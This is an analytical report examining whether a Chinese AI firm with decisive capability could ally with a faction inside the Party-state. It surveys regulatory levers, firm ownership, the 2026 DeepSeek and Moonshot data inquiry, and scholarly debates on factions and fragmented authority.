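# Could a Chinese firm with decisive AI ally with a faction inside the Party-state?

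## Who holds power over Chinese AI firms

China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) firms are mostly private companies. They operate under the Chinese Communist Party, which directs the government, the courts, the police and the army. Together, the Party and these institutions are usually called "the Party-state". A Carnegie Endowment paper recounts how, between 2020 and 2022, the authorities suspended the payments firm Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing firm Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. Much writing on Chinese AI concludes from such episodes that the Party-state can always restrain its AI firms too.

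That conclusion assumes that everyone who can give orders to a firm acts together, an assumption this report calls unitary leverage. It may well hold in ordinary times. But senior Chinese officials also compete for power, and some belong to factions, which are groups of officials bound by personal ties who help one another gain or keep power, whether or not they agree on policy. (Scholars disagree about how to tell a faction from a set of old colleagues.) Decisive AI is AI capability strong and exclusive enough to change who wins such a contest. A firm that had it might form an alliance with a faction, knowingly committing its capability in return for protection or a share of power. Some of the officials with the power to punish the firm would then be its allies.

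No published study seems to examine whether a Chinese firm with decisive AI could ally with a faction inside the Party-state. Research on Chinese elite politics is mostly separate from research on Chinese AI policy, so answering the question requires combining the two, with a good deal of inference.

### The institutions

Xi Jinping has been the Party's general secretary since 2012. He heads the Politburo, about two dozen leaders who decide major policy, and its Standing Committee, which makes the most important decisions and had seven members as of the last Party congress, in 2022. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the army and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. The top leader and the central bodies that answer to him make up "the centre", as distinct from provinces, ministries and individual leaders.

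Two Party bodies have power over every official's career. The Organisation Department selects and promotes senior officials, including provincial leaders, ministers and the heads of the largest state companies. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) investigates officials and can detain them. Since 2018 the CCDI has shared its offices and staff with a state body, the National Supervisory Commission, whose legal powers extend to people outside government whom it suspects of paying bribes. Investigators can therefore use those powers against a founder suspected of bribery who has never joined the Party, and few AI founders seem to have joined. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of the leading AI companies by a firm that traces Chinese corporate records, counts seven Party members on a 2025 roster of fifty-two leading figures in Chinese AI. Six of the seven are officials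 or laboratory directors, and the other is a chief executive.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage, and can also detain people. A Party commission for political and legal affairs oversees both ministries, the prosecutors and the courts.

The regulator most familiar to AI firms is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It licenses AI services for the domestic market, polices the data that leaves the country and can order a product off the market, all without going to court (Stan 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). The CAC is also the working office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, it was marginal in AI policy before 2020 and dominated technology regulation from 2020 to 2022, but had to share influence with the National Development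 and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, once growth faltered. Seven agencies signed the generative AI rules of July 2023. The CAC signed first and the NDRC second, and Chinese bureaucrats treat the order of signatures as one measure of rank.

The last group with power over AI firms is the provincial Party secretaries. A secretary outranks the provincial governor and has authority over the local police, the local discipline inspectors and the province's investment funds. A few secretaries are also national leaders. Chen Jining, for example, already had a Politburo seat when he became Shanghai's Party secretary in 2022. Provinces can also work very closely with their firms. In 2019, Zhejiang, the home province of the AI company DeepSeek, became the first to adopt a "chain leader system". Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) describes this as close coordination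 between senior local officials and the heads of industry associations, which extends Party-state control over supply chains.

### The levers and their holders

A lever is a particular means of making a firm obey, such as detention or licensing. The lever-holder is the person or organ whose order is needed to use it. The main levers over an AI firm look like this on paper:

| Lever | Effect on the firm | Lever-holder |
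|---|---|---|
| Detention | Removes a founder or executive | CCDI and the supervisory commissions; police; state security |
| Licensing and model registration | Opens or closes the domestic market | CAC |
| Export registration | Permits or blocks the transfer of models abroad | Ministry of Commerce; Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Listing approval | Opens or closes the stock market | China Securities Regulatory Commission, with the exchanges |
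| State investment | Supplies or withholds capital | Central funds and state companies; provincial and city funds |
| Computing power | Supplies or withholds data centres and chips | NDRC and other agencies; state telecom companies; provinces; for advanced American chips, the US government |
| Party cells | Give the Party a presence among the staff | Local Party committees |
| Special state shares | Give a state body a board seat for a tiny stake | State funds, one of them tied to the CAC |

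Detention is the harshest of these, and even within the anti-corruption system more than one body can order it. A provincial supervisory commission can decide to detain a suspect itself and need only report the decision to the national commission. Provinces also use milder restraints on people. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that Zhejiang's authorities screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters to stop recruiting from the firm. Some employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets. It is unclear from the reports whether Zhejiang does this on its own initiative or on instructions from Beijing.

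Licensing is more routine. Developers filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Export control is newer, at least for large models. According to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026), the commerce and science ministries opened a consultation on 16 October 2026 on a revised catalogue of controlled technologies. AI accounts for 23 of the proposal's 40 items. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, including when they license Chinese technology for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. The rule does not cover selling access to a model over the internet. Beijing had already forced Meta to unwind its completed purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese roots, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media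 says* (2026).

The securities regulator's importance grows with the number of firms seeking to go public, and there are several at the end of 2026. Ant's experience shows that the authorities can stop a listing at a late stage. For now, they are helping firms list. RTHK (2026) reported in June that Beijing was pushing to speed up technology listings, as Zhipu, an AI developer already listed in Hong Kong, announced plans to sell shares on the mainland.

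Control of computing power is the most scattered. The national plan to build data centres in the west of the country, "Eastern Data Western Computing", involves several agencies. Individual leaders also shaped the plan. A study in the Jamestown Foundation's collection reports that Li Zhanshu, later Xi's chief of staff, backed early plans for western data centres, and that support from other influential officials was probably key to making the poor inland province of Guizhou a hub. Firms also look for computing power on the open market. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* cites a Bloomberg report that the AI developer Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with restricted Nvidia chips, worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), according to documents filed with Beijing regulators. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a Chinese firm can get at least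 some of its best hardware by private contract, outside any state allocation.

Party cells and special state shares give the Party-state influence inside a company. Party rules call for a cell wherever three or more members work together, and the cell answers to the Party committee above it. A special state share is a stake of around 1% in a subsidiary, which a state body buys and which comes with a board seat. A fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took part in such a purchase at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2021. Unlike fines and bans, a board seat gives the state body early information and a say in the subsidiary's decisions. However, only the body that holds the share gets this access, and other parts of the Party-state learn only what it passes on.

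### The 2026 inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

A case from September 2026 shows the CAC at work. On 10 September Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of relaying requests through Claude to harvest its answers. Anthropic attributed the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba. It attributed about 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and more than 12.1 million within 14 days to DeepSeek.

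Anthropic's allegations were awkward for Beijing because of whose data they involved. It said DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed on requests from their own customers, who could have believed a Chinese model was answering them. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* gives two of the examples. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau had sent DeepSeek data for matching a person's movements against police records and identity numbers. Moonshot had forwarded requests involving footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them near army facilities.

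The CAC's next steps are known only from press reports, chiefly The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources. By that account, the regulator summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to both firms' offices to interview senior executives and staff, and wanted to gauge how serious any violation of the data security laws had been, according to the summary in The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty and neither firm had commented. Stan noted that her outlet had not verified the story.

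The regulator treated Alibaba more lightly than DeepSeek and Moonshot, although Alibaba's campaign was the largest. Jing Yang, one of the two reporters on the story, suggested this was because Anthropic's report contained detailed examples for DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the regulator followed those examples. Nothing in the public reporting points to a patron, meaning a senior official who protects and promotes people or firms in return for loyalty or services.

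No outcome of the inquiry seems to have become public. Yet within about a month a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek had completed its export registration, and by late November company records listed large state-owned companies among its new investors. So one part of the Party-state was apparently still investigating the firm while others were clearing its exports and buying its shares. Perhaps each body with power over DeepSeek was going about its own business. Or perhaps the centre wanted to warn and support DeepSeek at the same time, in which case the inquiry was never meant to do serious damage. Both explanations fit the reported facts, and the question behind unitary leverage is which one describes the system better.

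### Who owns the leading firms

At the end of 2026 the field consists of a few large technology companies with their own models (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei) and five independent developers that have pulled ahead of the other start-ups: DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot and Zhipu in Beijing, and StepFun and MiniMax in Shanghai. The mix of private, municipal and central government money differs among the five. WireScreen traced their Chinese shareholders in August 2026 and found that Tencent had invested in all five and Alibaba in three. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8% of its Beijing company. None of the company's thirteen direct shareholders was a government body, but WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that indirectly held a total of 18.1% through funds: the national pension fund had 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, and the central state-assets regulator,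 Shanghai and the city of Yangzhou had smaller shares. Shanghai state investment vehicles joined StepFun's funding round in January. Government bodies held 4.9% of Zhipu and Tsinghua University held 3.5%, and DigiTimes names state-backed investors from both Beijing and Hangzhou among Zhipu's earlier backers. MiniMax's largest outside shareholder was Alibaba, with 12.6%, and its founder controlled the company through shares with extra votes.

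DeepSeek's ownership has changed fastest. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, built it out of his hedge fund and took no outside money until 2026. In the first round, in June, investors had to put their capital into a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and locked up their money for five years. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays The Information's account. A second round then reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% of the first round, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. These state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life,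 all central state companies. Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports from registry filings.

The jump in state investors' share from 2% to 27% falls well short of a state takeover. The vehicle for the second round holds 17.265% of DeepSeek's operating company, so state investors' 27% of the round comes to a little under 5% of the firm, and most of that 5% carries no vote. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure, that demand for the shares exceeded supply, and that DeepSeek left its investors almost no room to negotiate. A threat to withdraw state money would therefore have little effect on such a firm in 2026. The state has more leverage through export, listing and licensing controls, because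 no private investor can replace a permit.

The municipal money may also matter because funds in Shanghai, Hangzhou, Beijing and Shenzhen answer to different local leaders, each of whom can claim some credit if a local champion succeeds and would share the embarrassment if it fell. WireScreen's figures show that several of these leaders would have a reason to speak up for a firm under investigation, but it is an inference that they would do so.

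### The argument in six premises

The case that a Chinese firm with decisive AI could ally with a faction, and escape the Party-state's control by doing so, comes down to six premises:

1. The levers over an AI firm have different holders.
2. Those holders belong to rival groups.
3. Chinese firms have served such groups before.
4. Decisive AI would be an unusually strong factional resource, meaning something that one group of leaders can use against another, as they use money, posts, police powers or secret information.
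5. A firm and a faction could make a bargain and keep it.
6. The centre could not break the bargain in time.

The table of levers gives the first premise only formal support, because two officials who hold different levers can still take orders from the same man. Xi heads the Politburo, the military commission and the Party commission behind the CAC. The argument could survive without the premise about precedent, since decisive AI would itself be unprecedented. It fails if any other premise is false, because a firm gains no protection from allies who hold no levers, and an alliance that the centre can break up within a week is hardly worth joining. The following sections test each premise separately.

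## What counts as a faction in the Chinese Communist Party

The second premise is that the officials with the relevant powers belong to rival groups. In a loose sense this is almost certainly true, since any two senior Chinese officials may well share a home province, a university or a former boss, and observers have named many groups on that basis. But a firm looking for protection would need officials who take risks for one another, and attending the same university doesn't guarantee that.

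So the personal ties and mutual help that define a faction both need a fairly strict reading. A personal tie has to last when an official changes jobs. The help has to go both ways, so the patron provides posts and protection, and his followers give him support or information in return.

An episode from 1988 shows how hard this can be to apply. That September, leaders around Premier Li Peng defeated a package of wage and price reforms that Deng Xiaoping had proposed and the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, had pressed for. *The Trouble with Factions*, by the China analyst Alice Miller, offers several explanations. Li's group may have believed in the planned economy, in which case they were a policy camp, and a change of mind would have ended the partnership. They may have been defending the planning apparatus in which many of them had made their careers, which is a ministry's interest that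 any successor would inherit. Or they may have wanted to weaken Zhao and Deng, whatever the merits of the reforms. Only this last motive is factional, and Miller points out that the group could have had all of these motives at once.

Shared background causes even more confusion. The "princelings", for example, are the children of prominent Party families. The definitions Miller discusses range from the children of a few revolutionary veterans to anyone whose parent served as an official at county level or above, which comes to thousands of people. Xi Jinping and his rival Bo Xilai are both princelings.

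A corruption ring also differs from a faction, because its members cooperate to make money. Miller puts the circle of Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, in this category. She finds it obvious that its members enriched each other, but much less obvious that they pursued power together. A ring can become a faction if its members start trading posts as well as money. A reasonable test for a faction is whether an official would give something up to help another when doing so would not advance his policy goals, benefit his ministry or bring him a bribe. Outsiders can rarely observe this, and much of the scholarly disagreement about factions comes from the different ways scholars try to identify them without that evidence.

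### Can one faction destroy another?

The academic debate goes back to Andrew Nathan's *A Factionalism Model for CCP Politics* (1973). Nathan based his model on the tie between a patron and a client. A client can recruit clients of his own, so a faction grows as a chain of these ties, which carries messages and favours. Relying on such chains keeps factions fairly small. A faction that grows into a formal organisation, where people obey because of rank, is no longer a faction in his sense. He also excluded groups of leaders who merely share an opinion.

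Nathan's main conclusion was that factions cannot eliminate one another. Each has a power base in a region or an institution that its rivals can't entirely remove. They can't take it over either, because a large faction that wins tends to split. He presented this only as an internally consistent description of what conflict would be like under certain assumptions.

Tang Tsou (1976), in *Prolegomenon to the Study of Informal Groups in CCP Politics*, disagreed about both the nature of the groups and how their contests end. He preferred the term "informal groups" and held that these can draw their strength from shared ideology and policy as well as from personal exchange. He also thought that contests in the Party end with a winner, writing that a group or coalition "can and does decisively defeat" a major rival and eliminate it.

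Party history up to the 1970s offers some support for both Nathan and Tsou. The losers of 1955, 1959 and 1966 were expelled or dismissed as cliques, and the arrest of the "gang of four" in 1976 permanently finished the group around Mao's widow. But Deng Xiaoping fell during the Cultural Revolution and again in 1976, and by the end of 1978 he had triumphed. The difference would matter a great deal to a firm choosing a patron. If Nathan is right, a firm whose patron loses can stay quiet and wait for the patron's faction to get another chance. If Tsou is right, the faction may not get one, so joining it is much riskier, and a faction that expects destruction has more reason to use whatever a firm can offer.

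Other scholars have asked why factions form. Lucian Pye (1980), in *The Dynamics of Factions and Consensus in Chinese Politics*, thought that officials join networks for security. He found these networks more sensitive to careers and power than to ideology, geography or policy, which is a good reason to leave policy out of the definition. Jing Huang (2006) argues that factionalism turns power into the overriding goal, whereas the usual account is that power struggles produce factions. He connects this effect with one-man rule, under which an official's safety depends more on personal loyalties than on rules.

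Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, argues in his 2008 book on factions and finance that leaders use bank credit to reward their followers, so they fight over control of lending. In later work on Mao's last years, he argues that an insecure leader may choose weak allies, such as people with few followers or a stain on their record, because they can't turn on him. A firm with decisive AI would be an unusually strong ally, and by Shih's reasoning a leader might find that alarming.

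All of these accounts predate Xi's third term, which began in 2022. Guoguang Wu argues in *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping* (2026) that the structure has since changed. Of the 25 members of the 2012 Politburo, he counts nine with a background in the Communist Youth League, the Party's youth organisation, or as aides to Hu Jintao, the previous general secretary. Eight others besides Xi had connections to Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin. Wu identifies no member at that point as clearly Xi's protégé. By 2017 at least twelve members were Xi's men, and in 2022 leaders who had their own networks and no close connection to Xi virtually disappeared from the Politburo.

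Xi has won the total victory Tsou described, but Wu doesn't think it ended factionalism. He writes of "sub-factions" under Xi, led by people such as Premier Li Qiang and Cai Qi, who runs the Party's central office. They compete for posts and safety, and can do so by bringing Xi evidence of a rival's corruption. Xi has an interest in preventing any of them from winning. Wu notes that the premier and vice-premiers come from different branches of Xi's network (Li Qiang from Xi's years in Zhejiang, He Lifeng from Fujian) and that each reports to Xi directly.

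Wu admits that he relies on judgement when he assigns leaders to factions, but it is hard to dispute that no independent senior leaders remain. This weakens the second premise. Rival groups probably still exist among the officials who hold the levers, but they compete for Xi's favour, and a patron who depends on that favour could help a firm against a competing sub-faction far more easily than against Xi himself.

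### The sceptics

In Hu Jintao's time, analysts commonly described elite politics as a contest between two camps. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Inner-Party Democracy*, for example, portrayed "one Party, two factions" in a balance of power. Miller's 2015 article is the best-known attack on this kind of analysis. She accepts that factions exist and considers the networks of Jiang and Hu beyond debate. But she argues that analysts rarely define factions, that they sort people into them arbitrarily, and that they then explain very little with them.

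Her best example is Liu Yunshan, who joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2012. Analysts commonly assigned princelings, officials from coastal provinces and economic specialists to Jiang's faction. They assigned commoners, officials from the interior and people with careers in propaganda or the Youth League to Hu's. Liu was a commoner from inland Shanxi who had spent three decades in Inner Mongolia, had been a Youth League official there, and had worked in propaganda for most of his life. Analysts still placed him in Jiang's faction. Li Yuanchao, then the vice president, fits either faction. He had served in the League's national leadership under Hu, but he was a princeling from a coastal province who had run the League in Shanghai while Jiang governed the city.

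The purges raise a similar problem. When Xi came to power, many observers counted him, the general Xu Caihou and Zhou Yongkang as members of Jiang's faction. Xi then brought both of the other men down. Either the three weren't all in one faction, or belonging to one mattered much less than the theory suggests. Miller adds that factional analysis didn't help explain the major policies of Xi's first two years, many of which Hu had already announced in his report to the 2012 congress.

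Later events contradicted part of Miller's argument. She thought factional competition increasingly took place within settled institutions and collective leadership, and pointed out that nobody had called Xi the leadership's "core". The Party gave him that title the following year, and he later took a third term, which the old norms would have denied him. But her objections to sorting leaders into factions don't depend on how strong the institutions are. If two competent analysts can put Li Yuanchao in opposite factions, a table of lever-holders by faction would be worthless.

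In his chapter in Unger's *The Nature of Chinese Politics*, Frederick Teiwes, a specialist on politics under Mao, describes the period after Mao as a move from obeying the leader to "normal politics". If most officials under a dominant leader are trying to work out what he wants and do it, two who act alike may have interpreted his wishes the same way rather than belong to the same faction. This is a serious problem for anyone studying Xi's third term, when one leader again dominates. Another objection is that ambitious officials spread their risk across several networks. An openDemocracy analysis calls this "patronage diversification" and says it makes fixed labels "lazy shorthand". An official who hedges this way might take a firm's help and still abandon it.

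Michael Pillsbury's *Personal Ties and Factionalism in Peking* (1975) offers a reasonable defence of the factional approach against two scholars who explained Chinese politics by issues alone. He asked why analysts should trust what Chinese leaders say in public about issues if those leaders are as deceptive as the two scholars believed. Biographies are at least objective, and he thought analysts could use them "with caution" to forecast behaviour.

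Official statements also call for caution. In December 2014 the Politburo declared that the Party would not tolerate factions, and state media soon named a "secretaries gang" and a "petroleum gang" linked to Zhou, as well as a "Shanxi gang" linked to Hu's former aide Ling Jihua. These were accusations against men who had already fallen from power. In earlier cases, such as the dismissal of Shanghai's Party secretary Chen Liangyu in 2006, the authorities didn't mention a faction. The Party's use of the word seems to depend as much on politics at the time as on the facts of the case.

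### Measuring factions

Researchers can't sit in on meetings, so they mostly work from official biographies. They look for pairs of officials who were born in the same place, attended the same university or worked in the same office, and treat the overlap as a possible tie. Then they check whether people with a tie to someone powerful rise faster. Franziska Keller, a political scientist, maps such ties as a network in which one official can have several patrons. That would suit a case like Li Yuanchao's better than a single label does, but she still infers the links from officials' careers.

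The most ambitious statistical study is *Factions in Nondemocracies* (Francois, Trebbi and Xiao, 2023). It combines a database of 1,968 members of the Central Committee, the body of a few hundred senior officials from which the Politburo comes, with more than 5,000 online biographies that include provincial leaders. The main analysis covers only the committees elected after Mao's death, up to the one of 2012. The detailed figures here are from the 2020 version of the paper and may differ slightly from the published ones.

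They code anyone who held a provincial or national post in the Youth League as a member of the League faction, and anyone who held an official post in Shanghai's Party organisation, government or legislature as a member of the "Shanghai Gang". They code princelings and military men separately and treat everyone else as neutral. Officials can belong to more than one group. Xi, for example, counts as both a princeling and a member of the Shanghai Gang, although he ran Shanghai for only a few months in 2007.

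Members of the League and Shanghai groups were about 10% more likely to win promotion than neutral officials. Princelings and military men had no clear advantage. The advantage changed with the leader. Having a general secretary from the same group raised the chance of promotion by 28.6 percentage points for League members and 10.8 for Shanghai ones. These are large effects, since only 15.6% of Central Committee members rise a level between one congress and the next. It is hard to explain this pattern only by the two groups attracting abler people, because ability doesn't jump whenever a new general secretary takes over.

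Francois and colleagues also looked at pairs of top jobs, such as a province's Party secretary and its governor. The League held both posts in 2.20% of cases, compared with the 4.12% expected if officials had been assigned at random. Colleagues of similar rank were therefore less likely than chance to belong to the same faction. This weakens the case for inferring a faction from a shared workplace, since two leaders who worked side by side may have had the job of watching each other. Francois and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and note that separate work on hometown ties in the Politburo is consistent with it.

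To measure how closely a group holds together, they built a model in which politicians decide how much support to give each candidate for a vacant post. A politician's support *s* for a candidate is

*s* = *e* + *θ*Δ if both belong to the same faction, and *s* = *e* if they don't.

Here *e* is the economic performance he expects if the candidate gets the job, Δ is the candidate's gain from the promotion, and *θ* is the faction's cohesion. If *θ* is 0, the members share only a background, and if it is 1, each cares about a fellow member's gain as much as his own. Support from senior politicians counts for more, and the candidate with the most support usually wins, though luck plays some part.

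The model also gives a reason why one faction so rarely gets both top jobs. Local leaders profit personally from the public goods they provide, and the profit on each unit shrinks as they provide more. Two leaders from different factions compete and together supply 2*v*/3 units, where *v* is the profit on the first unit, while two from the same faction hold back and supply 2*v*/(3 + *θ*). Politicians elsewhere foresee that the lower supply will hurt the economy, so they support someone from another faction for the second post.

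The economists then estimated the values that best reproduce the real promotions. Cohesion was 0.82 for the League and 0.85 for Shanghai, so in the model a same-faction pair would supply about a fifth less. For princelings it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which supports Miller's doubts about them. The top leader had 16.5% of the influence over promotions, each other member of the Standing Committee had 8%, and the rest of the Central Committee together had 27.5%.

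These results are impressive, but they don't show that a faction would protect its members. The study observes promotions and infers from them that patrons helped. A general secretary who promotes former colleagues because he knows what they can do could produce much the same advantage, without any obligation on either side. Supporting a colleague for a job is also easy compared with defending him once the discipline inspectors arrive. The one piece of evidence on protection is discouraging for a firm seeking a patron. In a separate sample of 2,465 officials, anti-corruption investigators had caught 193, and League and Shanghai members were caught roughly in proportion to their numbers, so membership apparently didn't protect them.

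The study's main estimates also describe a system that has largely disappeared, because its influence figures come from decades when several leaders shared power. In a simulation where one leader had all the influence over promotions, the checks between factions broke down and economic output fell by about 11%. This scenario may be closer to Xi's third term than the main estimates are, but it is only simulated and includes nothing like Wu's sub-factions.

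### The Tsinghua network

For several years observers have written about a "Tsinghua clique" in Xi's leadership, named after the Beijing university he attended. The clique is a good test of the definition because its members' careers are well documented and several have recently fallen from power. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, the label refers informally to officials who graduated from Tsinghua or are connected through it. They held thirteen posts of ministerial rank or above just after the 2022 congress.

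Chen Xi is the central figure in the Tsinghua group. He and Xi Jinping were roommates at the university in 1975, according to the South China Morning Post's profile *Chen Xi*. He stayed there for three decades and was its Party secretary from 2002 to 2008. In 2013 he became executive deputy director of the Party's Organisation Department (Brookings, 2022), and he later ran it. Some of the people who rose in those years had worked for him. The Diplomat's *The Rise of a New Tsinghua Clique in Chinese Politics* (2015) describes how Hu Heping held several posts under Chen at Tsinghua and then succeeded him as its Party secretary. Chen Jining, no relation, became a vice-president of Tsinghua in 2006, while Chen Xi was Party secretary. Chen Jining was later environment minister, mayor of Beijing and Party secretary of Shanghai, and he knew many of China's AI founders.

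The Tsinghua alumni had personal ties and a patron who could hand out jobs. Shan Wei, a political scientist in Singapore, told the South China Morning Post that they made up about a third of the provincial Party secretaries and governors newly promoted over five years. Shih agreed in the same article that the group was real, but thought it far less dominant than Xi's former colleagues from Zhejiang and Fujian.

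It is much less clear that Tsinghua itself was what mattered. The writer Desmond Shum, as reported by the Indian research centre CCAS, observed that the university produces thousands of graduates a year, who needn't be political allies. Dong Zhang, a political scientist in Hong Kong, suggested to the South China Morning Post that technocrats rose partly because they had few connections to the networks of Xi's predecessors. If so, Xi picked them partly for their isolation, and they were the kind of weak allies Shih describes. Cheng Li, who studies the careers of Chinese leaders, lists the Tsinghua connection among Xi's own networks, while Wu names Chen Xi as the leader of a sub-faction.

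The network has declined rapidly. Li Ganjie, a Tsinghua graduate who had taken over the Organisation Department from Chen Xi, lost that job in April 2025 and moved to a less powerful one. In June 2026 Chen Xi gave up his last major post, as head of the Central Party School. On 24 November the authorities announced that Chen Jining was under investigation. By then, according to Segye Ilbo, seven of the thirteen were out of their posts or under investigation.

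The newspaper doesn't list the seven, and its count combines officials who left their jobs with officials under investigation. Turnover at this level is high anyway. In the economists' data, about half of Central Committee members retire between one congress and the next. Seven departures out of thirteen in four years would not be remarkable if most were routine. But who fell is unusual, above all a sitting Politburo member whom many expected to join the Standing Committee in 2027.

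The official announcement, carried in Global Times' *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026), mentions suspected severe violations of discipline and law, but gives no details and doesn't mention a faction. Segye Ilbo relays an analysis in which investigators started with Cao Xingxin, an Organisation Department official punished in 2024 over corrupt appointments, and worked outwards to Chen Xi and the people he had promoted. Mao Shoulong, a political scientist in Beijing, instead sees the decline of a type of official, the independent-minded technocrat, who he argues never fitted a Party that rewards obedience. The authorities have since censored his essay making this argument, which taz's *Xi Jinpings Säuberungswelle* summarises. Both explanations are plausible, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

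Many reports describe Chen Xi promoting people, but none describes Tsinghua officials working together to make a decision, shield a colleague from investigators or oppose a rival. When Chen Jining was put under investigation, Shanghai's Party leadership promptly declared its support for the investigation, according to Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades*. This is weak evidence that the network didn't try to protect him, because such declarations are compulsory in practice and private efforts to save him could easily have stayed secret. Still, if the network existed to keep its members in power, it failed in his case.

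By the strict definition, the Tsinghua network as a whole hasn't been shown to be a faction. Chen Xi and the people who owed him their careers come closer, but they are a different group from the Tsinghua alumni. Cao, whom Segye Ilbo describes as one of Chen Xi's most trusted subordinates, had no Tsinghua background, and most Tsinghua graduates in government may have owed Chen Xi nothing. A firm that hired well-connected alumni hoping to gain a faction's protection could therefore end up with no ties to the patron or his followers.

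## Does the Party-state's leverage act as one?

The assumption of unitary leverage is that everyone in the Party-state with leverage over a firm obeys the same person. If so, factions would matter little to the firm. Writers on AI strategy seldom state this assumption. They usually imply it by making "China" or "the CCP" the subject of a sentence about what companies will do.

### The assumption in writing on AI

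In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, the Party's General Secretary decides in mid-2026 to nationalise Chinese AI research. The companies start sharing information at once, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional stand-in for China's front-runner. More than 80% of the country's new AI chips go to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The only resistance is mentioned in a footnote, where some companies that have already secured large chip orders don't want to give all their computing power to the national effort. The site's share of new chips still passes 90% by the end of the year.

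The story shows more disagreement on the American side. When someone suggests nationalising the leading American company, cabinet officials call the idea premature, advisers from the technology industry argue against it, and the President puts off the decision. In the story's 2026, Chinese hawks also have to win over a General Secretary who distrusts software companies. But that disagreement is about policy, and once he has decided, nobody asks how control of DeepCent would affect one leader's position against another's.

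Nothing like this had actually happened by the end of 2026. This doesn't refute the assumption, because the leadership may not have wanted to merge the companies.

Other writers make the assumption more briefly. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, China doesn't need a special effort to pool its AI projects because they "were already centralized anyway". In a post describing two possible versions of 2028, Anthropic warns of loopholes in "the CCP's access to compute" and then describes Chinese AI firms exploiting them, as if the Party and the firms were the same actor. Anthropic competes with those firms and wants tighter export controls, so it has little reason to emphasize the difference.

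Treating the Party-state as a single actor does no harm for many purposes. Someone estimating China's computing power in 2028, for example, needs the national total, and it hardly matters which ministry signs the permits. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 also supports the assumption. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes how agencies responsible for competition, data and labour all acted against internet companies that regulators had treated leniently for years. Regulators also restricted or blocked some of Tencent's mergers. By March 2022 the big technology companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value. Their owners responded by putting large sums into charity and socially useful projects, which suggests they thought they faced a single opponent.

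Some critics, Zhang reports, instead trace the crackdown to a power struggle before the Party congress of 2022. The China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette suggest that Xi's administration wanted to give officials a chance "to demonstrate their loyalty and competence". If they are right, the agencies moved together because their officials were competing to please the same leader. The Party-state's leverage would still act as one, but only as long as there was a single leader whom everyone wanted to please. Zhang gives less weight to infighting. According to the HKU Bulletin (2022), she starts from the hierarchical nature of power in China, which she traces to the Party's revolutionary past.

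### Fragmented authority

Specialists on Chinese policymaking have long emphasised how hard it is for Beijing to get its way. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the idea of "fragmented authoritarianism" in 1988. As Mertha (2009) restates it in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, the ministries and regions that have to carry out central policies bend them towards their own goals. They bargain with one another over the details, so policy tends to change in small steps.

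Mertha's examples come mainly from disputes over dams. An official in a seismological bureau can warn, without much fear of reprisal, that a dam would be geologically dangerous, because such warnings are his job. If his bureau keeps quiet, it risks looking useless when the government is cutting staff. Opponents of a dam at Yangliuhu, near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan, stopped arguing about economic development and presented the project as a threat to China's cultural heritage. That gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, a legitimate reason to intervene.

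An AI firm could presumably try something similar. If the CAC were investigating its handling of data, the firm could present its models as vital to industrial policy. That would give the economic planners a reason to object to a harsh penalty, and neither they nor the firm would be defying anyone.

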